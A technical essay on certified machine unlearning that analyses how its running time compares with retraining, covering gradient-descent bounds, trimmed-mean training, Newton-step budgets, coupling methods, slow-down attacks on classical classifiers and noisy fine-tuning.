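$$\Pr\left[T_U > \tau\, T_R\right] \le \beta$$

Retraining fails the third condition, a fixed untrained model fails the second, and the old model generally fails the first. The second condition covers both outputs because a designer could otherwise obtain the certificate by making the reference worse, as in the construction by Regehr and colleagues. The exact updates satisfy the whole definition with ε = δ = α = β = 0. For single deletions, τ can be about 0.000002 for the average and 0.000001 for the regression, again up to small constants.

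The designer has to fix τ and β before seeing the data. If τ could depend on the data set, a procedure would qualify even if the time it saved shrank towards zero on harder data sets.

The probability in the third condition covers the random choices of A and U but not the choice of requests, so it matters when the requester chooses. Q-k-means is unlikely to pick a point as an initial centre if the requester chose that point before training, but a requester who has seen the initial centres can force a slow deletion by requesting one of them. A strict version of the definition should therefore require the time limit to hold for every trained state that A might produce, with the probability taken only over U's random choices.

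A limit on expected time is enough to satisfy the third condition. If unlearning takes 1% of the retraining time on average, then by Markov's inequality it exceeds 10% of the retraining time with probability at most 10%. The condition does not limit expected time, because a procedure that satisfies it could still run forever with probability β. The operator could stop it at the limit and retrain instead, but this changes the distribution of the output, so δ may have to grow by as much as e^ε β. With ε = 1 and β = 0.01, that would raise δ from 0.00001 to about 0.027.

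### Why "for every data set" is the hard part

The exact updates take the same number of operations whatever values the data contain, so requiring a time limit to hold for every data set makes it no harder for them to meet. Most models have no such update, and gradient descent from the old model can take much longer on some data sets than on others.

*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* proves this with the average. If one of n numbers lies n × s above the average of the rest, deleting it moves the average by exactly s. In a set of a million numbers, deleting one that lies a billion above the average of the rest moves the average by 1,000. Because the deleted number can be arbitrarily large, no limit on this shift holds for every data set. Gradient descent corrects the average in one step, but in a regression with M = 10m, every tenfold increase in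 the distance between the old model and the new optimum adds about 11 steps. A single extreme example can therefore leave the old model farther from the new optimum than an arbitrary starting point would be, and unlearning then takes longer than retraining.

Earlier guarantees avoid this problem by restricting the gradients, the data or the requests. Neel and colleagues allow any data set and any sequence of updates, but their limit L on the gradients excludes extreme examples of this kind. Sekhari and colleagues assume that all the training data come from one distribution, and Ginart and colleagues assume random requests. Such assumptions may be reasonable when ordinary users withdraw their data. They are much less safe when an operator is removing examples that an attacker planted in a spam filter, because the attacker may have chosen examples that are slow to remove.

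### What counts as retraining time

The third condition compares unlearning time with retraining time, so its meaning depends on how one measures retraining. The accuracy target has a large effect on the ratio. In the regression example, retraining always needs 69 more steps than unlearning. At a loose target that takes 10 steps of unlearning, the ratio is 10 to 79, or 13%. At a strict target that takes 100 steps, it is 100 to 169, or 59%. The method would therefore meet a limit of τ = 0.2 only at the loose target.

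Experiments do not always use a single target. Ginart and colleagues stopped the baseline after ten iterations when they measured time, but let it converge when they measured the quality of the clusters. Both choices favour the baseline, so they don't exaggerate the speed-ups, but the experiments don't compare times at equal quality.

If T_R is the running time of the operator's own retraining algorithm A, the operator could pad A with useless gradient computations until any unlearning procedure met the time limit. T_R should therefore be the running time of the fastest known method that reaches excess risk α on the retain set, whether or not the operator uses it.

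The definition must also specify which computation counts. The third condition covers only the time after a request, so the million models trained in advance would satisfy it for a single deletion. A limit on training time and storage would exclude them. A method can also postpone computation until prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and searches them for each prediction, so deleting an example only means removing it from storage. Ginart and colleagues treat such methods as an exception to their definitions because the methods do their computation after training.

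Finally, elapsed time depends on the hardware. The analysis of DC-k-means assumes that one machine clusters the parts one after another. With 1,000 parts and 1,000 machines, the operator could recluster every part in the time it takes to recluster one. Full retraining would then finish as quickly as a deletion, even though, with a million points and ten clusters, the deletion processes only about 1% as many points and centres.

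## Running time that depends on how far the optimum moves

Certified methods based on gradient descent combine descent on the retain set with random noise, and Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, sort them by how they combine the two. Some add noise to the old model and then descend, some add a little noise at every step, and some descend first and add noise once at the end. Neel and colleagues use the last design, which is also the simplest. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* analyses it in a general form:

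1. The operator trains on the full data until the parameters are within a distance r of the full-data optimum, and keeps this model.
2. After a deletion request, the operator runs gradient descent on the retain set, starting from the old model, until the parameters are within r of the retain-set optimum.
3. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and publishes the result.

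The reference is a model trained on the retain set alone, with the same noise added. Before the noise is added, both it and the unlearned model are within r of the retain-set optimum, so they are at most 2r apart. This bound holds wherever the descent started, so the old model affects how long the descent takes but not the certificate.

### How close the descent has to get

The noise must be small enough to keep the model accurate. Noise of size σ on each of d parameters moves the model by a squared distance of dσ² on average. If the curvature is at most M, this raises the loss by at most Mdσ²/2 on average. For a tolerated excess risk of α, the paper sets σ² = α/(2Md), so the noise adds at most α/4 to the loss on average.

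Indistinguishability then limits the distance r. The paper measures closeness by *Rényi divergence*, which averages a power of the ratio between two probability distributions. For two Gaussians with the same σ and centres Δ apart, the divergence of order λ is λΔ²/(2σ²), as *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) shows. Let ρ be the largest permitted value of Δ²/(2σ²). A standard conversion, for which *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof, turns this limit into an (ε, δ) guarantee. With the best choice of λ, the result is

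$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ρ is about 0.021. Substituting Δ = 2r and the value of σ² above gives the required distance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\alpha\rho}{4Md}$$

Suppose M = 1, the lowest curvature m is 0.1, the model has 100 parameters and α = 0.01. Then σ is about 0.007 and r is about 0.0007. If accuracy were the only requirement, the descent could stop at a distance of 0.14 from the optimum, where the excess risk is at most 0.01. For indistinguishability, it must get about 200 times closer. Each step leaves at most 82% of the distance, so this takes about 26 extra steps.

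The same calculation explains why a larger model is not necessarily less accurate after unlearning. The operator can reduce σ as d grows and take a few more steps to compensate. In an experiment on least-squares regression, *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* found that the error of this method did not grow with the number of parameters, while the error of lazy differential privacy grew almost in proportion to that number.

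### The bounds for training and unlearning

Training starts at distance b from its target, the full-data optimum. Let s be the largest distance between the full-data optimum and the retain-set optimum over all forget sets of at most k examples. Unlearning starts at most r + s from its target, the retain-set optimum, because the old model may be up to r from the full-data optimum and the deletion moves the optimum by up to s.

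For strongly convex losses with curvature at most M, the paper's bound for training is

$$O\!\left(nd\,\log\frac{d\,b^2}{\alpha\rho}\right)$$

and its bound for unlearning is

$$O\!\left(nd\,\log\left(1+\frac{d\,s^2}{\alpha\rho}\right)\right)$$

Both leave out the dependence on M and m. The factor nd is the time one step takes to compute n gradients of d numbers each. The logarithm appears because every step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance.

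To put numbers into these bounds, one needs a value for s. If no single example has a gradient longer than L, then Van Waerebeke and colleagues show that

$$s \le \frac{k}{n-k}\cdot\frac{L}{m}$$

With a million examples, L = 1 and 10,000 deletions, s is at most about 0.1. Let b = 10 and keep the other values from above. The rate of gradient descent then gives these numbers of steps:

| Procedure | Starting distance | Target distance | Steps | Gradient computations |
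|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 0.0007 | 48 | 48 million |
| Unlearning 10,000 examples | 0.1 | 0.0007 | 25 | 25 million |
| Unlearning 100 examples | 0.002 | 0.0007 | 5 | 5 million |
| Unlearning one example | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 1 | 1 million |
| Retraining without noise | 10 | 0.14 | 22 | 22 million |

Full retraining is already exact unlearning, so an operator who retrains needs no noise and can stop at a distance of 0.14. That takes 22 steps, fewer than the 25 needed to unlearn 10,000 examples, although unlearning takes about half as long as retraining in the first two rows. With these numbers, unlearning stops being faster between 5,000 and 6,000 deletions, or about half a percent of the data. For 100 deletions, it is more than four times as fast as retraining.

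Neel and colleagues allow for this in their summary of results by comparing unlearning with retraining that stops at the accuracy of the published, noisy model. For a single deletion, retraining takes on the order of log(εn/√d) more steps than unlearning, so unlearning saves fewer steps when the model is larger or the guarantee is stricter.

### One example can move the optimum any distance

A limit on the gradients keeps s small, but some common losses have no such limit. In least-squares regression, the gradient grows with the prediction error, so L is finite only if the data and parameters stay within a bounded region. Without such a region, a single deletion can move the optimum any distance. In the earlier example of the average, deleting a number that lies n × s away from the average of the rest moves the average by s. Proposition 2 in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution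 Machine Unlearning* states the same result for data of any dimension, with the loss ½‖θ − z‖², where θ is the parameter vector and z is an example. The paper concludes that unlearning even one example can take longer than retraining.

However, gradient descent solves this problem in one step from any starting point, because the curvature is the same in every direction (M = m = 1). Unlearning and retraining therefore take equally long, whatever s is. The paper converts distance to time using general lower bounds for gradient methods. *On Lower and Upper Bounds in Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2014) explains that those bounds depend on the *condition number* M/m. At a condition number of 1, they do not rule out a one-step solution.

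A small change to the example makes the conclusion about time correct. Take two parameters and the loss

$$\frac{M}{2}(\theta_1 - z_1)^2 + \frac{m}{2}(\theta_2 - z_2)^2$$

The optimum is still the average, so the same deletion moves it by the same distance. If M = 10m, each step of the paper's size, 2/(M + m), multiplies the error in one parameter by −9/11 and the error in the other by 9/11. The distance to the optimum therefore shrinks to exactly 9/11 of its previous value. To reach the same target of 0.0007, gradient descent needs:

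| Distance the optimum moves | Steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 |
| 10 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 | 105 |

Retraining from a distance of 10 to the same target takes 48 steps, so unlearning is slower whenever the deletion moves the optimum by much more than 10. As the paper claims, the number of unlearning steps has no upper limit, but it grows only logarithmically with the distance the optimum moves. To move the optimum by a million in a data set of a million examples, the deleted example must be a trillion away from the average of the rest. Even then, unlearning takes only about twice as many steps as retraining to the same target, and about five times as many as retraining without noise. A larger condition number raises all these step counts but barely changes their ratios.

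The result also applies only to descent from the old model, which the exact update by subtraction avoids in both examples.

Distance matters much more when the loss is convex but not strongly convex. The standard guarantee for that case, which Neel and colleagues quote, limits the excess risk after T steps to M/(2T) times the squared starting distance. With M = 1, reaching an excess risk of α = 0.01 takes up to 5,000 steps from a starting point 10 away from the optimum, and up to 50 million from one 1,000 away.

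### Estimating the cost with one gradient pass

For a strongly convex loss, the operator can estimate the cost of unlearning before paying it. Let θ be the old model and g the gradient of the average loss on the retain set at θ. The gradient at the retain-set optimum θ_r is zero. An inequality that Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, derives from strong convexity then becomes

$$\langle g,\; \theta - \theta_r\rangle \ge m\,\|\theta - \theta_r\|^2$$

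The inner product on the left is at most ‖g‖ times ‖θ − θ_r‖. Dividing both sides by ‖θ − θ_r‖ gives

$$\|\theta - \theta_r\| \le \frac{\|g\|}{m}$$

Computing g takes one pass over the retain set. If m = 0.1 and g has length 0.01, the optimum is at most 0.1 away and 25 steps are enough. If g has length 100, the optimum may be as far as 1,000 away, and the operator should allow for 71 steps. The pass adds no computation if the operator goes ahead with the descent, because the first step needs the same gradient.

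The estimated distance can be too high by at most a factor of M/m, because the gradient's length never exceeds M times the true distance. With M = 10m, this error adds at most 12 steps to the estimated number. The operator need not take these extra steps, because the descent can stop once the gradient's length falls to mr. The inequality used to estimate the distance then guarantees that the model is within r of the optimum.

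Van Waerebeke and colleagues use a relation between gradients that further reduces the computation needed for the estimate. At the full-data optimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the average gradient on the retain set is −k/(n − k) times the average gradient on the forget set. To estimate how long it will take to remove 10,000 examples from a million, the operator needs to compute 10,000 gradients instead of 990,000. The old model may be up to r away from the full-data optimum, which adds less than 0.01 to the bound on the distance in this example.

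The operator can also use the estimate to choose where to start. If the old model seems too far from the optimum, the operator can begin from a fresh point with a smaller estimated distance. The certificate stays valid because it depends only on how close the descent ends to the optimum. Unlearning an extreme example then takes at most one pass longer than the guaranteed time for retraining to the same target.

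*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* suggests a different estimate that needs only the value of the loss. If the loss is never negative, the squared distance to the optimum is at most 2/m times the current loss. The estimate is less useful near the optimum, because the loss there is usually not zero. With an average loss of 0.5 and m = 0.1, it gives a distance of up to 3.2 and requires 42 steps, even if the old model is already at the retain-set optimum.

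### Why neural networks offer no such check

The gradient check relies on convexity, which guarantees that a model with zero gradient is at a global minimum. Without convexity, as Chewi notes, a zero gradient is necessary for a minimum but not sufficient. For example, (θ² − 1)² has a zero gradient at −1, 0 and 1, but 0 is a local maximum. If the old model is at 1 and retraining would lead to −1, the gradient is zero but the distance between the two models is 2. Dividing the size of the gradient by m does not bound this distance, because no positive m is a lower limit on the curvature everywhere.

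Neural networks also have many equivalent minima. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour, so two retraining runs can end with very different parameters. *f-FUM* (2026) points out that the minimum of the retain-set loss may differ from the parameters that rerunning the training algorithm would produce. Knowing the distance to that minimum is therefore not enough to determine the distance to a retrained model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for preventing and undoing memorisation, describes non-convexity as a key barrier to certified unlearning for deep networks.

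The general theorem in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* requires the loss to be smooth and have a unique global minimum, but not to be convex. It also requires an optimiser with a known limit on the time it takes to reach that minimum. No such limit is available in general for deep networks.

Another possibility is to require convexity only near the old model. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) suggests that its proof should still hold if the new minimum stays in the same valley as the old one and the loss is strongly convex throughout that valley. The gradient at the old model is not enough to confirm either condition, because it gives the slope at only one point.

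*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses a high-probability bound on the distance between the trained and retrained models. This distance is usually much smaller than the worst case, so the method can add less noise. But measuring it directly requires retraining models for comparison, which uses the computation that unlearning is meant to save.

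### Training that ignores extreme gradients

The gradient check detects a distant optimum only after a deletion request. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* proposes a remedy during the original training. At every step, the operator computes the gradients of all n examples. For each parameter, the operator discards the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. This *trimmed mean* replaces the ordinary average. If five examples give the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 and k = 1, the ordinary average is 202 but the trimmed mean is 3. Up to k extreme examples therefore cannot pull the model far away, even if an attacker planted them to make deletion slow.

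After a deletion request, the operator descends on the retain set with ordinary gradients and adds noise as before. The new bound on unlearning time is

$$O\!\left(nd\,\log\left(1+\frac{d}{\alpha\rho}\cdot\frac{k}{n}\cdot E\right)\right)$$

where E, the *interpolation error*, is the average squared length of the individual gradients at the retain-set optimum. These gradients cancel out on average, but each one is zero only if the model fits that example perfectly. The bound depends on the size of the forget set but not on its contents, so a deleted example a trillion away costs no more than an ordinary one.

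The saving can be small once the constants are included. According to the paper's proof, the squared distance from the old model to the retain-set optimum is at most about 90kE/(m²n). For k = 1,000 deletions from n = 1,000,000 examples, with m = 0.1 and E = 1, the distance may be as large as 3, and unlearning takes up to 42 steps. If the model fits the retained data much better, with E = 0.0001, the limit falls to 19 steps.

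For a single ordinary deletion with E = 1, the guarantee is 25 steps, whereas plain training with the gradient limit L = 1 needed one. Loose constants may explain part of the difference. But trimmed training does not generally end at the full-data optimum, so the operator may have to move the model some distance no matter which example is deleted. For the same reason, the operator can no longer estimate the running time from the forget set alone and needs a pass over the retain set.

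The theorem requires a strongly convex loss with limited curvature, and the operator must choose k before training. It also limits the forgotten fraction:

$$\frac{k}{n} \le \min\left\{\frac13,\; \frac{12\,m}{5\,(M-m)}\right\}$$

With M = 10m, this allows the operator to delete about 27% of the data. But the published proof does not work for fractions that large. It limits the error of the trimmed mean by a factor

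$$c = \frac{6k}{n-2k}\left(1+\frac{k}{n-2k}\right)$$

and a later step needs c(2M/m − 1) to be at most ½. If k is a third of n, then c = 12, and the condition fails even when M = m. With M = 10m, it holds only up to about 0.4% of the data. The theorem may be true for larger fractions, but they need a different proof.

Trimming also affects the model in use before anyone requests a deletion. It discards extreme gradients from both planted examples and genuine but unusual ones. If the unusual examples represent a small group of people, the model may serve that group worse.

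The paper tested the remedy on a linear regression with 1,000 synthetic examples. The experimenters added 1,000 to the labels of 1, 100 or 450 examples, trained with and without trimming, and then unlearned the altered examples. Without trimming, unlearning took up to ten times as many iterations. The results were similar on 16,512 examples from California Housing, a standard data set of districts. Unlearning slowed down with both methods as the forget set grew, but more so without trimming.

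The factor of ten in these experiments is the difference in speed between two unlearning methods. A rough calculation from the synthetic set-up suggests that the gap between plain unlearning and retraining is much smaller. The true model has 100 parameters drawn from a standard Gaussian, so it is about 10 away from zero. Deleting one altered example also moves the optimum by about 10, so plain unlearning of that example should take about as long as retraining from zero. With 450 altered examples the distance is roughly 200, but the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the distance, so this adds only a handful of steps.

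The larger forget sets also fall outside the theory. Deleting 45% of the data exceeds the stated limit of a third, and the proof already fails at 10% for every condition number. The experiments also use ρ = 10, which corresponds to an ε of about 31 when δ = 0.00001. This guarantee allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 10¹³. A stricter guarantee would add about the same number of steps to both methods, so the plain method would then be less than ten times slower.

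## Methods that retrain when a check fails

An operator who does not know whether unlearning will be fast can try an update that takes little computation, check the result, and retrain only if the check fails. Most deletions are quick, but some take at least as long as full retraining. The running time depends on the data, chance, or both, so papers on these methods usually report an average time or the number of deletions between retrainings.

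### A Newton step with an error budget

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, designed a method of this kind for logistic regression and similar linear models with a penalty on large parameters. Let w be the old model, Δ the gradient of the deleted example's loss at w, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss on the retain set. Like Sekhari and colleagues, they have the operator take a single Newton step:

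$$w' = w + H^{-1}\Delta$$

For logistic regression, this step only gets close to the new optimum, so the gradient on the retain set is small but not zero. The direction of this gradient can reveal something about the deleted example.

To hide it, the operator adds a random term bᵀw to the loss during the original training, where each entry of b is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The updated model is then the exact optimum for a slightly different b. The (ε, δ) guarantee holds as long as the length of the leftover gradient stays within a budget of

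$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}$$

For σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is about 2.3. Leftover gradients from successive deletions can add up, so the operator keeps a running total:

1. For each request, compute the Newton step and an upper bound on the leftover gradient it creates.
2. Add this bound to the total.
3. If the total is within the budget, publish the updated model. Otherwise, retrain from scratch with a new random b and reset the total to zero.

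The number of deletions possible before retraining depends on how tight the bound is. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, the worst-case bound for one deletion is 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of training examples. With λ = 0.001 and a million examples, the bound is about 1, so the budget covers only two deletions. With 10,000 examples, the bound is about 100, so the first request triggers retraining.

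Guo and colleagues use a bound computed from the actual data and Newton step. On MNIST it was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case bound, which allows far more deletions before retraining, but it also makes the running time depend on the data. Removing an example that strongly influenced the model requires a large step and uses up more of the budget. In a task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest steps and removing typical ones the smallest.

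The measured times show how much a cheap update saves:

| Data | Deletion | Retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (3s and 8s) | 0.04 s | 15.6 s | 390 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.07 s | 61.5 s | about 880 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.48 s | 124 s | about 260 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours | 20,000 |

Only the MNIST model works directly on the raw data. For SST and LSUN, a neural network trained on public data converts each example into features, and the operator unlearns only from the linear model trained on those features. For SVHN, the network is differentially private, and the retraining time includes training that network again.

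On LSUN, the model could handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, but supporting that many lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, which means almost 50% more errors. One retraining per 10,000 deletions adds about 0.01 seconds to the average deletion time, but the request that triggers it takes over two minutes instead of half a second.

### Keeping the old model when retraining could have produced it

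*Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) uses a different check, which gives exact unlearning. Suppose training on the full data returns model A with probability 60% and model B with probability 40%, while retraining would return each with probability 50%. If the old model is B, the operator keeps it. If it is A, the operator keeps it with probability 5/6 and otherwise switches to B. The final model is then A or B with equal probability, exactly as after retraining, but the operator changes the model only 10% of the time.

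The operator has to switch to B in these runs, because retraining from scratch would return A again in half of them, and A's probability would be 55%.

A rule that pairs the old result with the new one in this way is called a *coupling*. The lowest probability of a change that any coupling can achieve is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If adding or deleting one example never moves the output distribution by more than ρ in this distance, some coupling changes the model with probability at most ρ after a single deletion. It is hard to carry out the coupling with much less computation than retraining.

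The first of two algorithms by Ullah and colleagues trains by gradient descent on small random batches and records which examples each batch contained. When a deletion request arrives, the operator checks whether any batch contained the example. If none did, the batches are already a random sample from the retain set, and the operator keeps the model. Otherwise, the operator retrains from the first step that used the example. With T steps, batches of m examples and a training set of n examples, the probability of retraining is at most Tm/n.

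This check takes almost no time, but a low probability of retraining requires a training run that ignores most of the data. If the probability ρ is 1% and there are n = 1,000,000 examples, training can compute only 10,000 gradients. The bound on excess risk is then 1/√(ρn) = 0.01, ignoring constants.

The second algorithm adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step and is more accurate when the model has few parameters. For each step that used the deleted example, the operator substitutes another random example and recalculates the gradient. If the recorded noisy gradient is at least as likely under the new data as under the old, the operator keeps the step. Otherwise, the operator keeps it with probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old. When a step fails this check, the operator replaces its noisy gradient with a mirror image, which plays the same role as switching to B,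 and retrains from there.

Over k requests, a coupling that keeps the model with probability at least 1 − ρ needs at most 4kρ retrainings on average. With ρ = 1%, 1,000 requests need at most 40 retrainings on average. At this ρ, with a million examples and 100 parameters, the bound on the second algorithm's excess risk is about 0.004, again ignoring constants.

Ullah and colleagues liken the method of Neel and colleagues to a Monte Carlo algorithm, which finishes in a fixed time but may give a wrong answer, because the method has a fixed running time and an approximate guarantee. They liken the coupling methods, which have an exact guarantee and a random running time, to a Las Vegas algorithm, which always gives a right answer but takes a random amount of time.

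Ullah and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 60,000 MNIST digits, with 200 steps and batches of 50, and then processed 300 deletions and 300 additions. A given digit has about a 15% chance of appearing in at least one batch, so without noise roughly 90 of the 600 requests should trigger retraining. More noise led to fewer retrainings, and a small amount reduced them considerably with little loss of accuracy.

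The couplings also work for neural networks, because exactness does not require a convex loss. The noisy algorithm's limit on retraining requires bounded gradients, which the operator can enforce by shortening long ones. The network's accuracy then has no guarantee, so the operator has to test it.

### A tree that limits what a deletion affects

*From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (Ullah and Arora, 2023) improves the trade-off between accuracy and time with training algorithms that go through the data once in random order and use running sums of gradients. The algorithms store noisy sums over blocks of examples in a binary tree, so each of the n examples contributes directly to only about log₂ n blocks, or about 20 for a million examples. In a simple list of running sums, changing an early example would alter every later sum.

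To delete an example, the operator moves the last example into its place and adjusts the sums that contained either of them. The operator then compares probabilities, as before, for the sums on the path from the deleted example to the top of the tree. If every sum passes, the deletion takes only two gradient computations. If a sum fails, the operator reflects that sum's noisy value and retrains from that point.

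For smooth convex losses, the excess risk on new data is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\sqrt d}{\rho n}$$

and V deletions cause about ρV retrainings on average, up to logarithmic factors. With a million examples, 100 parameters and ρ = 1%, both terms are 0.001. The saving in computation therefore costs no more accuracy than the ordinary error from limited data. For logistic regression, ρ can be as low as n^(−1/4), or about 3% for a million examples, without changing the order of the error, regardless of the number of parameters. A deletion then takes about 30,000 gradient computations on average instead of a million.

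However, the logarithmic factors can be large. The proof shows that the probability of retraining after one deletion is at most ρ log n. For a million examples and ρ = 1%, this bound is 20%.

Ullah and Arora assume that requests do not depend on the algorithm's random choices. As with Q-k-means, a requester who saw the internal state of the 2021 algorithm could force retraining each time, by requesting the deletion of examples that had appeared in its batches. Such requests may also affect the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work by Gupta and colleagues on the concern that efficient methods may stop imitating retraining faithfully when requests depend on previous outputs.

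### What an attacker can gain

The number of deletions that Guo and colleagues' method can handle is an average for ordinary examples. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) tested the method against a *slow-down attack*, in which an attacker who controls some user accounts submits slightly altered examples for training and later asks the operator to delete them. The altered examples use up the error budget faster, so the operator has to retrain more often. The attacker aims to waste the operator's computing power, as in a denial-of-service attack, and need not make the model's predictions worse.

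Marchant and colleagues counted how many requests the operator could handle between retrainings. The last two columns below convert their counts into average time per deletion, assuming that a cheap update takes a thousandth of the retraining time:

| Data | Requests between retrainings, ordinary | Under attack | Share of retraining time, ordinary | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (all digits) | 71.6 | 18.5 | 1.5% | 5.2% |
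| MNIST (3s and 8s) | 132 | 8.15 | 0.9% | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 119 | 38.9 | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| HAR (sensor data on human activity) | 42.2 | 8.95 | 2.4% | 10% |

The attack made the average deletion about 3 to 13 times slower, but even in the slowest case, unlearning was about nine times faster than retraining. The accuracy of the original model changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so an operator monitoring accuracy would not notice the attack. The attacker did not need the other users' data. On MNIST, an attacker with similar data reduced the number of requests between retrainings to 19.0, almost as low as the 18.5 achieved with the real training data.

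The attack's effect depended heavily on the operator's settings. With a weak penalty and little noise, the attack reduced the number of requests between retrainings on the 3s and 8s from 5.8 to zero. Every malicious request triggered retraining, and unlearning took slightly longer than retraining alone because the operator also computed a useless update. With the strongest penalty and the most noise, the operator could still handle 512 requests between retrainings under attack, but the model's accuracy was about 92%, compared with almost 97% for the best setting.

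Marchant and colleagues conclude that existing definitions of unlearning "do not place practical bounds on computation" and that theory should treat indistinguishability, accuracy and computation together. Their experiments support this for methods whose checks depend on the data. The attack cannot slow exact updates with a fixed running time, such as those for linear regression and naive Bayes. It also cannot slow a method that always runs for a fixed number of iterations, but Marchant and colleagues warn that it may then prevent proper erasure.

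Filtering out the malicious examples is difficult because small alterations are hard to detect. Rejecting every example with a large influence on the model would also exclude some genuine ones, such as the oddly shaped digits. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) still describes the attack as needing further investigation. The robust training in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* addresses the attack directly, because its time limit does not depend on the contents of the forget set.

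The coupling methods also keep the expected number of retrainings within the proven bound when an attacker chooses both the data and the requests without seeing the algorithm's random choices. This holds for the first algorithm by Ullah and colleagues because the probability of retraining depends only on how often the batches sample an example, not on what the example contains. It holds for the noisy versions because the limit on the gradients restricts the effect of any one example.

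A better check might also help Guo and colleagues' method, because they found that the true leftover gradient was much smaller than the bound that triggers retraining. Before retraining, the operator could measure the true gradient with one pass over the retain set and keep the updated model if the gradient's length was within the budget. An attacker who knew about this check might still find examples that leave a large true gradient.

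### Limiting the time of the slowest deletion

An operator can limit the worst-case running time of any unlearning method by stopping it if it hasn't finished within a fixed fraction c of the retraining time, and then retraining. The total time is at most (1 + c) times the retraining time, so with c = 0.1 the slowest deletion takes at most 10% longer than retraining. The following calculation, which does not come from any of the papers above, shows how this *time cap* affects the guarantee.

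Suppose first that, for a given data set and forget set, the method either always reaches the cap or never does. The capped procedure then returns a retrained model in the first case and the method's usual output in the second. Both satisfy the (ε, δ) guarantee, so the cap does not affect the guarantee.

Now suppose that the method reaches the cap with probability q because of its own random choices. Let u(S) and r(S) be the probabilities for the uncapped method and full retraining, as before, and v(S) the probability for the capped procedure. The capped and uncapped procedures return the same model except when a run reaches the cap, so u(S) and v(S) differ by at most q. This gives

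$$v(S) \le u(S) + q \le e^{\varepsilon} r(S) + \delta + q$$

$$r(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} u(S) + \delta \le e^{\varepsilon} v(S) + \delta + e^{\varepsilon} q$$

The capped procedure therefore satisfies the guarantee with the same ε, and δ rises by at most e^ε q, as given earlier for stopping a run at its time limit. For ε = 1 and q = 1%, the increase is at most about 0.027.

An increase can be unavoidable if slow runs tend to produce particular models. Suppose an exact unlearning method would return a certain kind of model 1% of the time, as retraining does, but always reaches the cap before returning one. The operator then retrains, which produces that kind of model only 1% of the time, so its overall probability falls from 1% to 0.01%. An observer who sees such a model therefore has strong evidence that it came from ordinary retraining.

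If the running time is independent of the model that the method would return, δ stays the same. Otherwise, the probability q of reaching the cap must be very small. To add no more than 0.00001 to δ at ε = 1, the method can reach the cap in at most about four of every million runs. A low average running time does not ensure this, because Markov's inequality gives far too loose a limit on q.

The same issue affects Guo and colleagues' check, because the running total depends on the old model and therefore on the random vector b. When the check fails, the operator draws a new b, so values of b that tend to cause failures become rarer among unlearned models than among retrained ones. The operator could avoid this by retraining with the old b. The coupling methods don't need this correction, because their retraining steps are designed to produce exactly the right distribution.

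In the worst case, these methods take only slightly longer than retraining. On LSUN, a failed check adds about half a second to a two-minute retraining, so the slowest deletion takes about 0.4% longer than retraining alone. Anyone who can see the delay may learn that retraining took place.

A time limit far below the retraining time is much harder to meet. If every deletion must finish within 10% of that time, the operator cannot retrain when a check fails. The operator could add enough noise to satisfy the guarantee, but the model might become useless. To also keep the model accurate, the operator needs a method that succeeds within the limit on every data set and for every permitted request.

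## Why fixing the number of steps in advance can remove the advantage

Koloskova and colleagues' method for neural networks, *noisy fine-tuning*, has a running time the operator knows before any request arrives. Its certificate holds for every data set and forget set and requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss. According to *SoK*, methods that certify unlearning for non-convex losses typically use some form of noisy fine-tuning. But the certificate does not guarantee accuracy, and its generality makes it hard for the method to be both accurate and faster than retraining.

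### How noisy fine-tuning works

The method has three stages:

1. If the old model's list of parameters is longer than C₀, the operator shrinks it to that length.
2. The operator takes T noisy gradient steps on the retain set.
3. The operator continues with ordinary training on the retain set.

Each noisy step changes the parameters θ as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\,(g_t + \lambda\,\theta_t) + \xi_t$$

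Here γ is the step size, and g_t is the gradient on the retain set, shrunk to length C₁ if it is longer. The term λθ_t, known as *weight decay*, pulls the parameters towards zero. The last term, ξ_t, is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every parameter. The ordinary training at the end cannot weaken the certificate, because it uses only the noisy model and the retain set.

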